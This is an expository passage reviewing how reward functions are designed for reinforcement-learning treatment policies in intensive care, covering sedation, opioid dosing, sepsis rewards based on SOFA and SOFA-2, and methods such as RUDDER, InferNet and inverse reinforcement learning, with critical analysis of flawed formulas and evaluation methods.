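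As with heparin, the formula barely distinguishes mild from severe departures from the range, which is dangerous with an opioid. If a patient's breathing slows from 8 to 4 breaths a minute, which is life-threatening, the reward falls by only 0.012. A one-point drop in pain raises it by 0.067, more than five times as much. Once a patient is breathing too slowly, the immediate reward therefore does little to discourage giving more morphine.

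Clinicians gave morphine in 5.8% of hours, and the policy also recommended it in 99% of those hours. This agreement is weak support for the policy, because the policy recommended morphine much more continuously than clinicians gave it, and a policy that always recommended morphine would have agreed with clinicians in every hour when they gave it. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues did not estimate how patients would fare under the policy.

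*Patient-Specific Sedation Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, 2021) trained a program to set hourly doses of propofol and fentanyl, an opioid. The reward was based on targets for blood pressure and depth of sedation, with a small penalty for the amount of drug. The targets were a mean arterial pressure of 65 to 85 mm Hg and a score of 3 to 4 on the Riker Sedation–Agitation Scale, which runs from 1 (unarousable) through 4 (calm and cooperative) to 7 (dangerously agitated).

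They also used the heparin formula, but it doesn't work for a range only one point wide, because its second term starts to cancel the first before the first has risen far. Eghbali and colleagues describe the sedation term as close to 1 within the target range, but the printed formula never gives more than −0.51:

| Patient's condition | Term in the reward |
|---|---|
| Sedation score 4 (calm and cooperative) | −0.54 |
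| Sedation score 7 (dangerously agitated) | −0.94 |
| Blood pressure 75 mm Hg (in range) | +1.00 |
| Blood pressure 55 mm Hg (too low) | −1.00 |

Correcting low blood pressure therefore counts about five times as much as calming a dangerously agitated patient. That ratio came from applying a formula designed for a 40-second range to a one-point range, and nobody chose it on clinical grounds.

The program received this reward only if the patient had moved closer to the targets since the previous hour, so it would earn nothing for keeping a patient in both ranges all day. The discount factor was 0.001, which means a reward one hour later counted for a thousandth of its value. Later effects, such as a slow build-up of the drug, therefore had almost no influence on the program's choices.

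The study reports that patients would spend 91% of their stay in the sedation range under the policy, compared with 83% under clinicians, and 82% in the blood pressure range, compared with 55%. But the policy's figures depend on a neural network's predictions of how patients would respond, while the clinicians' figures come from real patients. Sedation scores had a standard deviation of 1.04 under clinicians and 0.07 under the policy. Real patients' scores are unlikely to vary so little, so the network probably made sedation look easier to control than it is.

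Someone had to choose the ranges and weights for all these rewards. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao instead tried to infer clinicians' goals from their sedation decisions.

### Preventing delirium

A follow-up by Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, *Reinforcement Learning Approach to Sedation and Delirium Management*, added delirium to the reward. Every four hours, the program could earn up to one point each for sedation level, blood pressure and the absence of delirium. They also made the sedation curve ten times steeper, which largely fixed the problem with the narrow range. They projected that the time patients spent delirious would fall from 73% of their stay to 4%. Such a large effect from adjusting three drugs is hard to believe without a trial.

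Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, based the reward only on delirium. Every six hours, their program chose the dose of dexmedetomidine, a sedative that slows breathing less than propofol does. The reward was −1 if delirium occurred, +1 at the end of a stay without it, and zero at every other step. The drug can cause a slow heart rate and low blood pressure, but neither affected the reward. Death didn't either, so under the rule as written, the program would receive +1 for a patient who died without becoming delirious.

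The policy recommended roughly half the dose that clinicians gave. The lower dose may be enough, but the recommendation could also result from a bias in the records. Clinicians gave an average of 0.24 micrograms per kilogram per hour to patients who developed delirium and 0.15 to those who did not. If they raised the dose because a patient was becoming agitated, the policy could have learned to give less of the drug even though the drug did not cause the delirium.

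Lee and colleagues trained the policy on 2,531 admissions in Seoul and estimated its value in two ways, which gave opposite answers:

| Method | Learned policy | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict returns | 0.39 | −0.05 |
| Importance sampling, which reweights actual patients | −0.48 | 0.28 |

The importance-sampling estimate for the learned policy is almost useless because its effective sample size is about three admissions. The fitted Q-evaluation comparison has a different problem: it seems to have undervalued the clinicians by about 0.3, which is most of the learned policy's apparent advantage. In the records, 68% of admissions passed without delirium, so the clinicians' average return was about 0.36 before discounting. The importance-sampling estimate of 0.28 for the clinicians is consistent with that, but the fitted Q-evaluation estimate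 of −0.05 is too low.

They also tested the policy on 274 admissions from Salzburg, where the database had no delirium assessments. Patients there counted as delirious if they had received certain drugs, including antipsychotics and clonidine, so the same reward formula measured something different than it did in Seoul. By this definition 61% had delirium, compared with 32% in Seoul.

Lee and colleagues suspect that their sparse reward made credit assignment difficult, and they suggest adding an intermediate reward based on the patient's sedation score. This reward would also discourage oversedation.

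### A direct measure of consciousness

During surgery, the immediate goal is narrower: to keep the patient unconscious, but not more deeply than necessary. Anesthetists can track this with the bispectral index, which runs from 100 in a fully awake patient to 0 when the monitor detects no electrical activity in the brain. In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014) used it for a very simple reward:

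r = −|measured index − target index|

The program received this reward every five seconds. Propofol takes about 2.7 minutes to reach its peak effect on the index, so the program had to connect doses with effects over minutes instead of days. It still had to plan ahead, because if it gave too much propofol, it could only wait for the patient's body to clear the drug.

A fast, direct measure also makes it practical to learn by trial and error in a simulator. Pharmacologists already have equations for how propofol spreads through the body and affects the brain, so Moore and colleagues could simulate its effects instead of inferring them from confounded treatment records. Their program trained on 50 million simulated episodes before it controlled propofol in 15 healthy volunteers. They report more accurate and stable control than in published studies of other controllers, but they did not compare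 the controllers directly.

*Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown, 2020) made that comparison in simulated patients. The reward used the patient's true level of unconsciousness, which the simulator computes exactly but no hospital monitor can measure exactly. The program's typical error was 1.7% of the target, compared with 3.4% for a standard controller. Part of the gain may come from training the program on many kinds of patient, since Schamberg and colleagues tuned the standard controller for one average patient.

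The bispectral index is still a surrogate marker, and activity in the facial muscles can raise it. Moore and colleagues note that rapid fluctuations in the index seem to reflect untreated pain more than wakefulness. A program that responded to these fluctuations might give more propofol to a patient who needed an opioid. *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning* (2023) used a stepped reward for vital signs instead of a continuous one, partly to keep the policy from reacting to abnormal fluctuations.

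Even perfect control of consciousness would solve only part of the problem in intensive care, because staff also have to decide how deep the sedation should be and how many days it should last.

### Adding survival to pain relief

In sepsis, researchers began with survival and added faster signals to make learning easier. In sedation they began with the faster signals, and survival was missing:

| Study | Comfort or sedation level | Blood pressure | Breathing | Leaving the ventilator | Delirium | Survival |
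|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lopez-Martinez and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Eghbali and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Eghbali and colleagues, follow-up | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lee and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Romero-Hernández and Camara, joint policy | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |

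Two of the studies could not have rewarded survival, because their data contained only survivors. Prasad and colleagues excluded patients who died, reasoning that better weaning was unlikely to have saved them. All the patients in the 2021 study by Eghbali and colleagues survived.

Romero-Hernández and Camara suspected that a reward for short-term relief alone could favor treatments that lower reported pain but make death after discharge more likely. To test this, they used 47,144 stays from 30,087 patients in MIMIC-IV. Every hour, their program chose doses of four kinds of drug: opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines (another group of sedatives) and dexmedetomidine. The reward for each hour was

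r = −w₁ × pain/(T × maximum pain) − w₂ × [last hour of the stay and the patient died]

Here T is the length of the stay in hours, w₁ and w₂ are the weights on pain and death, and the square bracket is again 1 or 0. The reward includes deaths up to 30 days after discharge but applies the penalty in the last hour of the stay.

Dividing by T turns the pain penalties into an average over the stay. This avoids the NEWS2 sepsis reward's bias toward early death. But extra hours without pain also improve the score, even if the patient didn't need to stay that long.

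They trained two policies with the same algorithm and data, setting w₂ to zero for the pain-only policy and to ten times w₁ for the joint policy. Under the joint weights, one death counted as much as the worst possible pain throughout ten stays. Lowering every patient's average pain by one point on a 0-to-10 scale would therefore count as much as lowering mortality by one percentage point.

Those figures ignore the discount factor of 0.99 per hour, which weakens the death penalty in long stays. Measured from the start of the stay, death counts about six times as much as the worst possible pain throughout a 100-hour stay, but only about 1.6 times as much for a 300-hour stay.

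Both policies were penalized for departing from the clinicians' doses, and on average both stayed close to them. Romero-Hernández and Camara measured how closely each patient's actual doses matched each policy, using stays held out of training. Closer agreement was correlated with higher mortality for the pain-only policy and lower mortality for the joint policy. It was associated with less pain for both.

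The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses, as measured by the Elixhauser Comorbidity Index. As the index rose, the pain-only policy recommended more opioid and less propofol relative to what clinicians gave, while the joint policy recommended less opioid and more sustained propofol. Neither policy's inputs included the patients' diagnoses, so both must have responded to signs of these illnesses in measurements and past treatment.

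The joint policy's pattern is clinically plausible. Frail patients are more vulnerable to opioid side effects. Romero-Hernández and Camara also cite studies in which balanced combinations of opioids and propofol led to shorter stays and less time on a ventilator than sedation based mainly on opioids.

### Could illness severity explain the result?

The two policies differed only in the weight on death, so the study is good evidence that this weight can change the recommended doses. It is much weaker evidence that the joint policy would save lives. Romero-Hernández and Camara describe the effects as modest, and the correlations don't adjust for how ill the patients were.

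Severity of illness could produce correlations in these directions. Because propofol lowers blood pressure, clinicians tend to avoid it in patients whose pressure is already dangerously low. Patients who receive a lot of propofol may therefore be more likely to survive for reasons unrelated to the drug. Propofol doses were a main contributor to the joint policy's link with lower mortality.

Opioid use could bias the results in the other direction, because staff often give opioids for comfort when they withdraw life support. Those patients receive high doses and nearly always die, so a policy that favors opioids will look dangerous even if the drugs shortened nobody's life. For a similar reason, the AI Clinician study excluded patients whose treatment had been withdrawn, but Romero-Hernández and Camara don't describe doing so.

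The pain results give another reason for caution. Agreement with the joint policy was more strongly linked to low pain than agreement with the pain-only policy was. Yet the best possible policy for pain alone must control pain at least as well as any policy that also aims to improve survival. Either the pain-only policy was poorly trained, or agreement partly reflects something other than the effects of treatment, such as how ill the patients were. In general, agreement measures can't show which explanation is right.

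Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings preliminary and observational. They did not use off-policy evaluation to estimate the value of either policy, and they leave that and tests in other hospitals for future work. They also compared only one nonzero weight on death with a weight of zero. Training with several weights, and repeating each run from different random starting points, would show whether valuing survival consistently shifts the policy from opioids to propofol.

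Pain matters for its own sake, so it belongs in the base reward alongside survival. How to weight the two is a judgment about what patients would want, so more data could not settle it. Weighting survival ten times as heavily as pain might suit someone likely to recover, but it could lead to too little pain relief for a dying patient who wants above all to be free of pain.

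## What clinical knowledge does an intermediate reward need, and what does it cost?

Weighing pain against survival is only one of the judgments that go into a reward. A designer who wants to reward signs of progress has at least six decisions to make:

| Decision | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|
| Which markers to reward | Which measurements respond to the treatment and affect survival |
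| Which direction is good | Whether a rise means the patient is better or worse, and up to what point |
| Which range is normal | The limits for this kind of patient and this laboratory |
| How much each marker counts | How large an improvement is worth a given change in the chance of survival |
| Over what delay | How soon the treatment changes the marker |
| What to do with old or missing values | Why staff didn't repeat the test |

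A reward term can even have the wrong sign. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, trained a program to adjust ventilators and printed its reward in an appendix, *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*. One term uses the ratio of the oxygen pressure in a patient's arteries to the fraction of oxygen in the air she breathes. A higher ratio means healthier lungs, but the reward as printed subtracts a point when a low ratio rises by more than 20% and adds one when it falls by that much. A term for dead space, the portion of each breath not involved in gas exchange, also looks reversed. Both terms would be right if the researchers calculated each change as the old value minus the new one, but the appendix doesn't say they did.

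Setting a normal range requires evidence about where danger begins. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) sets its limit at a SOFA score of 6 because an earlier study found that mortality rises sharply above that score. The penalty depends on the hyperbolic tangent of the score minus 6, so it changes a lot between 5 and 7 but very little between 9 and 20.

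Data can help a little in setting the weights. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* found that each extra point on the first day multiplied the odds of dying in intensive care by 1.38, which would turn a 10% risk into about 13%. In the 2017 sepsis reward that Raghu and colleagues designed, survival and death differ by 30 reward points, so that increase in risk is worth about one reward point, eight times their penalty for a SOFA point. But the 1.38 comes from comparing different patients, and a treatment that lowers the score by a point may not lower the risk by as much. Adding the full one-point penalty to a reward that already includes survival would also count survival twice, unless the SOFA term is a potential.

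The delay can come from the score itself. SOFA uses the worst values in a 24-hour period. If a designer recalculates it every four hours over the previous 24, a recovery can take a day to appear in the score, and the credit then goes to a treatment given up to six steps after the one that helped.

Researchers disagree about how to use old test results and vital signs. The SOFA-2 rules carry the last result forward after the first day, on the grounds that staff who don't repeat a test probably think the patient is stable. *medR* instead gives a result less weight as it ages, because a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is weak evidence of how the patient is now. The SOFA-2 study provides some support for carrying results forward. Mortality was 19.3% among patients with complete data, against 9.5% in the whole group, which suggests that staff measure more when they are worried.

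Missing values on the first day count as zero under the same rules. This is reasonable for describing a patient but awkward for a reward based on changes. If nobody measures a patient's bilirubin on Monday, her first day, and it is 4 mg/dL on Tuesday, her score rises by two points. The program then penalizes whatever treatment she was receiving when the blood test was done.

### Seven rewards for the same patients

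Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, show how much the choice of markers might matter. They used 14,012 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, one-hour steps and the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Their method, called DIRL-MT, rewards changes in up to three pairs of markers:

- SOFA and quick SOFA, a short bedside version, which come from the diagnostic criteria for sepsis.
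- Mean arterial pressure and lactate, which come from the criteria for septic shock.
- Arterial oxygen pressure and prothrombin time, a clotting test. A decision-tree method picked these two as the markers most important for mortality.

The program learned the weights from clinicians' past decisions. Yu and Huang then estimated mortality under each policy:

| Markers in the reward | Estimated mortality |
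|---|---|
| SOFA and quick SOFA | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| Oxygen and prothrombin time | 14.7% |
| SOFA scores, blood pressure and lactate | 14.1% |
| SOFA scores, oxygen and prothrombin time | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, oxygen and prothrombin time | 11.3% |
| All six | 12.2% |
| Clinicians' own decisions | 14.5% |

An intermediate reward based only on blood pressure and lactate, the markers most people would think of first for septic shock, produced the worst policy. Adding oxygen and prothrombin time produced the best one. Adding the SOFA scores as well made the policy slightly worse, so more clinical knowledge did not always help.

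These percentages are estimates, not counts of deaths. Yu and Huang used past records to draw a curve relating estimated return to mortality, then estimated each policy's return and read its mortality off the curve. They don't say which reward they used to draw the curve. If each policy's return is in units of its own reward, the seven percentages aren't comparable.

The doses are another reason for doubt. Clinicians most often gave high doses of both treatments, while all seven policies favored medium doses. If the policies recommend such similar treatment, it is hard to see how mortality could range from 11.3% to 17.2%.

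The printed formulas here also count a rise in lactate or prothrombin time as positive, although either usually means that a patient is getting worse. A negative weight would correct this, but the study doesn't report the learned weights.

### Why a SOFA reward penalizes treatment

Clinicians know SOFA and it predicts death, but its cardiovascular score depends partly on the treatment, so it may be a less safe marker than it looks. A patient with a mean arterial pressure below 70 mm Hg and no vasopressor gets 1 point. In the original score, any dose of norepinephrine up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute gives 3 points, and a higher dose gives 4. *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* notes that even an infusion well below 0.1 gives 3 points if it runs for an hour.

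Counting norepinephrine use as a sign of severity makes sense when describing a patient, because someone who needs the drug to keep a normal blood pressure is sicker than someone who has a normal blood pressure without it. But using the same measure in a reward penalizes giving the drug.

The 60-year-old woman with pneumonia has a pressure of 56 and no vasopressor, so she has 1 cardiovascular point. Her team starts norepinephrine at 0.08, as the guidelines recommend, and her pressure rises to 68. Because she is now on the drug, her cardiovascular score rises from 1 to 3. With a reward based only on changes in SOFA, the program loses two points for this step unless another organ improves by as much within the same few hours. If the team later stops the drug too early and her pressure falls from 72 to 66, her cardiovascular score drops back to 1 and the program gains two points.

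The two amounts cancel if she comes off the drug before her record ends, but the penalty remains if she is still on it when the record ends. The penalty would do no lasting harm if it came from a true potential function, with the final value set to zero and the drug dose included in the patient's state.

The reward can also penalize the wrong decision. If the score for a four-hour step already includes the norepinephrine dose given in that step, the resulting rise in the score lowers the reward for the previous step. This penalizes the earlier treatment, which may have been fluids, because the patient later needed norepinephrine.

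With the weights from the 2017 reward, starting norepinephrine lowers the reward by only 0.25 points. The effect is much larger in rewards that use SOFA alone. No one has measured how much this effect changes the learned doses.

A designer may have good reason to discourage vasopressors, which can do harm. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated patients for testing treatment policies, combines a smooth SOFA-based score with an explicit penalty on vasopressor use. A clinician who reads that reward can see the explicit penalty and question its size, whereas the vasopressor penalty inside SOFA is easy to miss.

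### What the 2025 revision changes

SOFA dates from 1996. According to *Rationale and methodological approach underlying the development* (2025), drugs, devices and patient outcomes had changed so much since then that the score needed revision. SOFA-2 keeps the six organ systems and the 0 to 24 scale but changes many of the thresholds.

It also adds a separate scale, based on blood pressure alone, for places where vasopressors are unavailable or for patients who won't receive them. The table shows the same woman's cardiovascular points at several moments in her treatment. The last column applies the blood-pressure-only scale to her for comparison, although it isn't meant for patients like her.

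| Pressure (mm Hg) | Norepinephrine (µg/kg/min) | Original SOFA | SOFA-2 | Pressure alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 68 | 0.08 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 72 | 0.15 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 72 | 0.30 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 72 | 0.50 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

SOFA-2 reduces the penalty for starting a low dose from two points to one. It also separates doses that the original score treated alike. Raising the dose from 0.15 to 0.50 now carries a two-point penalty, where previously it carried none.

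Scoring blood pressure alone removes the penalty but rewards starting norepinephrine, and a patient who needs a very high dose to reach 72 scores as healthy. The designer therefore has to choose a marker that discourages the drug, choose one that encourages it, or include both and decide how to balance them.

SOFA-2 reverses the incentive for some decisions. The original score ignores vasopressin, so if staff add it and can then reduce norepinephrine from 0.20 to 0.10, the score falls from 4 to 3. Under SOFA-2, a second vasopressor adds a point, so the same change raises the score from 2 to 3. Kalimouttou and colleagues included SOFA in their reward for the decision to add vasopressin.

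The scores for other organ systems also depend on treatment. In SOFA-2, a patient with badly damaged lungs can score 3 or 4 points only if she is on breathing support, such as high-flow oxygen or a ventilator, or if that support is unavailable or ruled out. Starting support can therefore raise the score. The kidney rules avoid much of this problem, because a patient who meets the criteria for dialysis gets 4 points whether or not she receives it.

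Among 289,000 American patients, 40% had a lower total under SOFA-2 than under the original SOFA, typically by three points, and 11% had a higher one. A fixed limit such as 6 therefore selects a different group of patients under SOFA-2. Researchers can recalculate their rewards with the new score, which *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* has already computed in MIMIC-IV, but they would then have to retrain and retest their policies.

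### Time, trial and error, and new hospitals

Using an established score saves a designer a lot of work. Developing SOFA-2 took a panel of 60 intensive-care experts, several rounds of structured voting and data from 3.3 million patients. But the panel designed the score to describe organ failure, not to judge four hours of treatment, and it prioritized clear description over predicting death where the two conflicted.

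No panel has agreed on the weights for an intermediate reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* reports that experts typically design dense rewards by ad hoc trial and error, and warns that these rewards can overfit, suiting the setting where they were tuned but not others. Trial and error is also less informative in a hospital, because researchers can't see how patients would do under each version of the reward.

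*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses weights chosen after experiments with several sets. In its reward, one death counts as much as 50 points of change in SOFA, compared with 240 points in the 2017 reward. Both rewards use the same markers for the same illness, but the weight of a SOFA point relative to a death differs almost fivefold between them.

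Other researchers avoid the search by copying. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) reuses the 2017 weights, but its printed formula applies the lactate weight to SOFA as well. Programming it as printed would give a change in SOFA 16 times its intended weight. In the 2022 formula, the printed lactate term subtracts a value from itself, so it is always zero. These are probably misprints rather than programming errors, but others copy the printed version.

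Rewards also transfer poorly between hospitals. *medR* planned to use a published ventilation reward based on ventilator-free days, but had to use another because the first gave too little information in its patients. Heparin targets depend on the chemicals each laboratory uses. Even SOFA can't be fully scored everywhere. Five of the ten patient groups in the SOFA-2 study lacked the data to score the cardiovascular part above 1 point. *Prognostic discrimination of SOFA-2 vs. SOFA-1* could not claim to have calculated the score in a fully equivalent way across its three groups of patients.

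### Guidelines as a source

Written guidelines are one source of clinical knowledge that experts have already agreed on. den Hengst, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care*, translated ventilation guidelines by hand into rules for a program trained on MIMIC-III. Some rules limited the ventilator settings the program could choose, and a filter enforced them strictly. Others described desirable conditions in the patient, and the researchers turned these into intermediate rewards.

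The filter made the policies choose safe settings more often, at little cost in estimated 90-day survival. The intermediate rewards had no positive effect.

The gain in safety is partly automatic, because a filter that enforces a guideline produces policies that follow it. The finding that estimated survival fell only slightly is more useful, but it is uncertain because the estimates for the learned policies used few patients' records.

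One study can't show that guideline-based rewards never work. A plausible reason for the difference is that a filter can apply a rule about a ventilator setting directly, by allowing or blocking the setting, while a rule about the patient's condition has to be converted into a number of points, which guidelines don't provide. Guidelines may also cover only the start of treatment, as the sepsis guidelines cover only the first few hours.

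### Is reward design the bottleneck?

Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup (2025), in *Reward the Reward Designer*, argue that reward design is what holds back reinforcement learning in clinical care. Medicine has no natural reward like the score in a game, so researchers have to craft, validate and interpret one. Basu et al. propose that researchers benchmark and publish reward designs, and that the field treat them as contributions in their own right.

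The misprints, unexplained weights and unpublished weights in sepsis research support the call for publication. But reward design may not be the main bottleneck, because even a perfect reward would not remove confounding from the records.

The effort of writing a reward by hand may also be worthwhile, because someone has to state what counts as a good result and how much, and other people can then disagree. In the ventilation reward from Roggeveen and colleagues, for example, a patient admitted from home who leaves intensive care in the second week earns 200 points if she eventually goes home and 100 if she goes to a nursing home. If she dies in intensive care that week, she gets −100 or less. Losing her independence therefore counts at most a third as much as losing her life. Some patients would put it higher and others lower, but they can all see the figure. The reward also penalizes a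 death in intensive care on day 29 twice as much as one on day 27, which is hard to defend.

This argument works only if researchers publish the whole reward, and even then reading the formula isn't enough. Riachi and colleagues point out that designers can't always tell whether a program trained on a given reward will do what they want. In *Trajectory Inspection*, clinicians therefore look at the results. The method picks out cases where the policy recommends surprisingly aggressive treatment or the model predicts a surprisingly good outcome, and clinicians compare the simulated course with what happened in hospital. This takes more of their time, but it uses a skill they already have, since most intensive-care doctors would recognize a dangerous course of treatment sooner than a badly chosen weight in the reward.

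## Can a dense reward be built without hand-written clinical rules?

There are four main ways to build a dense reward without choosing its markers and weights by hand. Researchers can train a network to predict death and reward falls in the predicted risk, train a network to divide the final outcome among earlier decisions, infer clinicians' goals from their treatment choices, or use a language model to design the reward.

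### Rewarding a fall in predicted risk

Peng and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict death from a patient's current measurements. The reward for each step was the fall in the predicted log-odds of death, where the log-odds of a risk p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Training the network determines how much weight lactate gets relative to creatinine, so nobody has to choose it.

| Change in predicted risk | Reward | Deaths avoided per 100 patients, if the prediction is right |
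|---|---|---|
| 50% to 40% | 0.41 | 10 |
| 20% to 10% | 0.81 | 10 |
| 2% to 1% | 0.70 | 1 |

The last two rewards are nearly equal, although the fall from 20% to 10% avoids ten times as many deaths. As a result, the reward can favor a dangerous gamble. Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of death. One treatment reliably lowers the risk to 5%. Another is equally likely to lower it to 0.5% or raise it to 20%, for an average of about 10%. The reliable treatment earns 0.75 and the gamble earns 1.14 on average, so the program chooses the gamble, which causes about twice as many deaths.

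Using the risk itself as the score would fix this, but Peng and colleagues chose log-odds because the predicted risks varied over a fairly small range. Log-odds also suit how they trained the network, using equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors even though only 12% of the patients died. That training makes every predicted risk too high, but the error in log-odds is about the same for every patient and cancels when the program subtracts one prediction from the next.

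Even a network that predicts death very accurately can be a poor guide to treatment, because it learns which measurements accompany death under the care patients received, not what happens when a treatment changes those measurements. For example, a large volume of fluid dilutes the blood and lowers the creatinine concentration, so the predicted risk can fall even though the kidneys are no better. If the network's inputs include the vasopressor dose, the predicted risk may rise whenever a clinician starts the drug, because the sickest patients receive the most. The dataset included that dose, but the study doesn't list which columns the predictor used.

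Peng and colleagues report an accuracy of 73.1%, which is hard to interpret. Predicting survival for everyone would be right for about 88% of their patients, so 73.1% is impressive only if the test data, like the training batches, contained equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died.

Peng and colleagues added no separate reward for survival. Before discounting, a patient's rewards therefore add up to the fall in the log-odds of death between the first and last set of measurements, and a patient who dies soon after reassuring results counts as a success. They acknowledge that they optimised for low risk rather than for mortality itself, and explain that they could not have evaluated the policies reliably on mortality.

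Peng and colleagues' best policy combined deep reinforcement learning with a method that copies the treatment of similar survivors. Its estimated return was 5.03 or 5.72, depending on the estimation method, compared with 3.76 for physicians. Taken literally, 3.76 means that the average patient's odds of death fell about 40-fold during the recorded stay, for example from a risk of 50% to one of 2%. Such a large drop is implausible, so the scale of the predictions or the return estimate is probably wrong. The deep-learning part alone recommended the maximum dose of both fluid and vasopressor 3.8 times as often as physicians gave it. Peng and colleagues suspected that the neural network that estimated the action values caused this, so the reward may not be the cause.

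In *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) used the log-odds of death in hospital as a penalty at every step, instead of rewarding the change in log-odds. A patient with an 80% risk then adds a penalty of 1.39 points per step, so a quick death can receive a smaller total penalty than a slow recovery. They planned treatment only 20 hours ahead, which limits the incentive to favour a quick death. They also trained the predictor on a separate group of patients, which is sensible because a network can memorise which of its training patients died.

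This design still uses clinical knowledge. Parbhoo and colleagues chose the log-odds on clinicians' advice. Someone also has to decide which deaths to predict, which inputs to leave out because they record treatment, and whether the predicted risk falls for the right reasons.

### Spreading the final outcome over earlier steps

A risk score can differ from the patient's actual outcome. *Return redistribution* avoids this by dividing the reward for that outcome among the steps that led to it. The best-known method is RUDDER, proposed by Arjona-Medina and colleagues. A network processes a patient's record from the beginning and, after each step, predicts the final return. The reward for a step is the change in that prediction.

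Suppose survival earns 100 points, and the network predicts a return of 80 for the 60-year-old woman with pneumonia before her treatment begins. After three steps of treatment its predictions are 70, 85 and 95, so the steps receive rewards of −10, +15 and +10. She survives, and a final correction of +5 raises the total from 95 to 100. Together with the initial 80, these rewards add up to 100, the same as the reward without redistribution.

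Each patient's total reward stays the same, so the best policy does too, as Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove for records without discounting. They also describe an ideal redistribution, in which the reward right after each decision reflects its full expected effect and the expected reward from all later steps is zero. The value of a treatment is then the average reward that immediately follows it, and the program no longer has to pass a survival reward back through 17 earlier decisions.

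That ideal is hard to approach because later measurements can hide the cause of an outcome. If a patient's last blood test shows severe acidosis, a network can predict her death from that test alone, attributing none of it to the fluid overdose two days earlier. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". RUDDER usually addresses it by giving the network the changes between states instead of the states themselves. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) does the same. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that the method still relies on the hypothesis that a network trained to predict the return will identify the steps that mattered.

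RUDDER learned much faster than standard methods on artificial tasks with long delays, and it improved scores in Atari games, most clearly in those with delayed rewards. In those tests, the program could keep playing to produce new episodes. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* updates its version of the network after every 25 new episodes, so the predictions keep up as the policy improves. Researchers working from hospital records can't update their network this way. It predicts what would happen if clinicians kept treating the patient as usual, and a step that looks good under usual care may not be good under a new policy.

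Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues (2021), in *InferNet for Delayed Reinforcement Tasks*, used a simpler method and tried it on sepsis. Their network looks at one step at a time and gives a reward for that combination of state and treatment. Training adjusts the network until the rewards in each record add up to the final outcome:

final outcome ≈ f(s₀, a₀) + f(s₁, a₁) + … + f(s_T−1, a_T−1)

For one patient, this equation barely constrains the rewards. A survivor's 100 points could all go to the first step, or to the last, or 200 could go to one step and −100 to another. Different patients pass through similar states, though, and only some ways of dividing the points fit all of them. A model the size of the AI Clinician has 18,750 combinations of state and treatment, but its training set had 13,666 patients, each contributing one total, which is too few to determine a separate reward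 for every combination. A neural network fills in the missing information by giving similar rewards to similar states, which may not be right.

Sanz Ausin and colleagues first tested InferNet on a 14-by-7 grid with nine squares that gave or took a point. They hid the individual points and gave the program only the total at the end of each episode. Standard Q-learning with this delayed total did no better than random moves, while Q-learning with the rewards InferNet inferred did as well as with the true ones. In an offline version, however, the program needed about 150 recorded episodes with the inferred rewards and only 10 with the true ones. In 40 Atari games, InferNet beat the delayed reward in 32 and matched or beat the true immediate rewards in 8.

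With random noise added to the rewards, it matched or beat the immediate rewards in 23 games. This is encouraging for medicine, where outcomes are noisy, but the noise in these tests averaged out to zero, whereas confounding biases results in one direction.

Sanz Ausin and colleagues tested InferNet on preventing septic shock, using 2,964 hospital visits in which the patient developed shock and 2,964 in which the patient didn't. They report that InferNet did at least as well as the delayed reward and an earlier inference method in their offline tasks.

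The games are also a much easier test than sepsis because each game awarded points at every step. The researchers added up the points and trained the network to recover them from the total. A patient's survival isn't the sum of 18 hidden scores, because a dose of fluid may help only if a vasopressor follows, and no fixed number of points for the fluid can express that. A good result in a game therefore shows that the method can find step-by-step rewards when they exist.

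Redistribution needs less clinical input than any of the other methods here. For example, nobody has to know that falling lactate is good. People still have to define the outcome and choose the measurements, and Sanz Ausin and colleagues used expert clinical rules to select their patients.

### Inferring goals from clinicians' decisions

Clinicians have goals when they treat a patient, even if they can't put numbers on them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a way to find a reward that would explain their recorded decisions. Yu and colleagues applied it to the same problem as Prasad and colleagues, deciding every ten minutes how to manage ventilation and sedation, with propofol as the sedative.

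The method assumes that clinicians usually choose the better treatment but sometimes don't. The probability of choosing treatment a in state s is proportional to

exp(α × Q(s, a))

where Q is the treatment's value under the reward being tested, and α sets how reliably clinicians pick the best option. With α = 1 and only two options, worth 2 and 1, clinicians would choose the better one 73% of the time. The program proposes a reward, works out the treatment values it implies, calculates how probable the recorded decisions would be, and repeats this with other rewards to find those that fit best.

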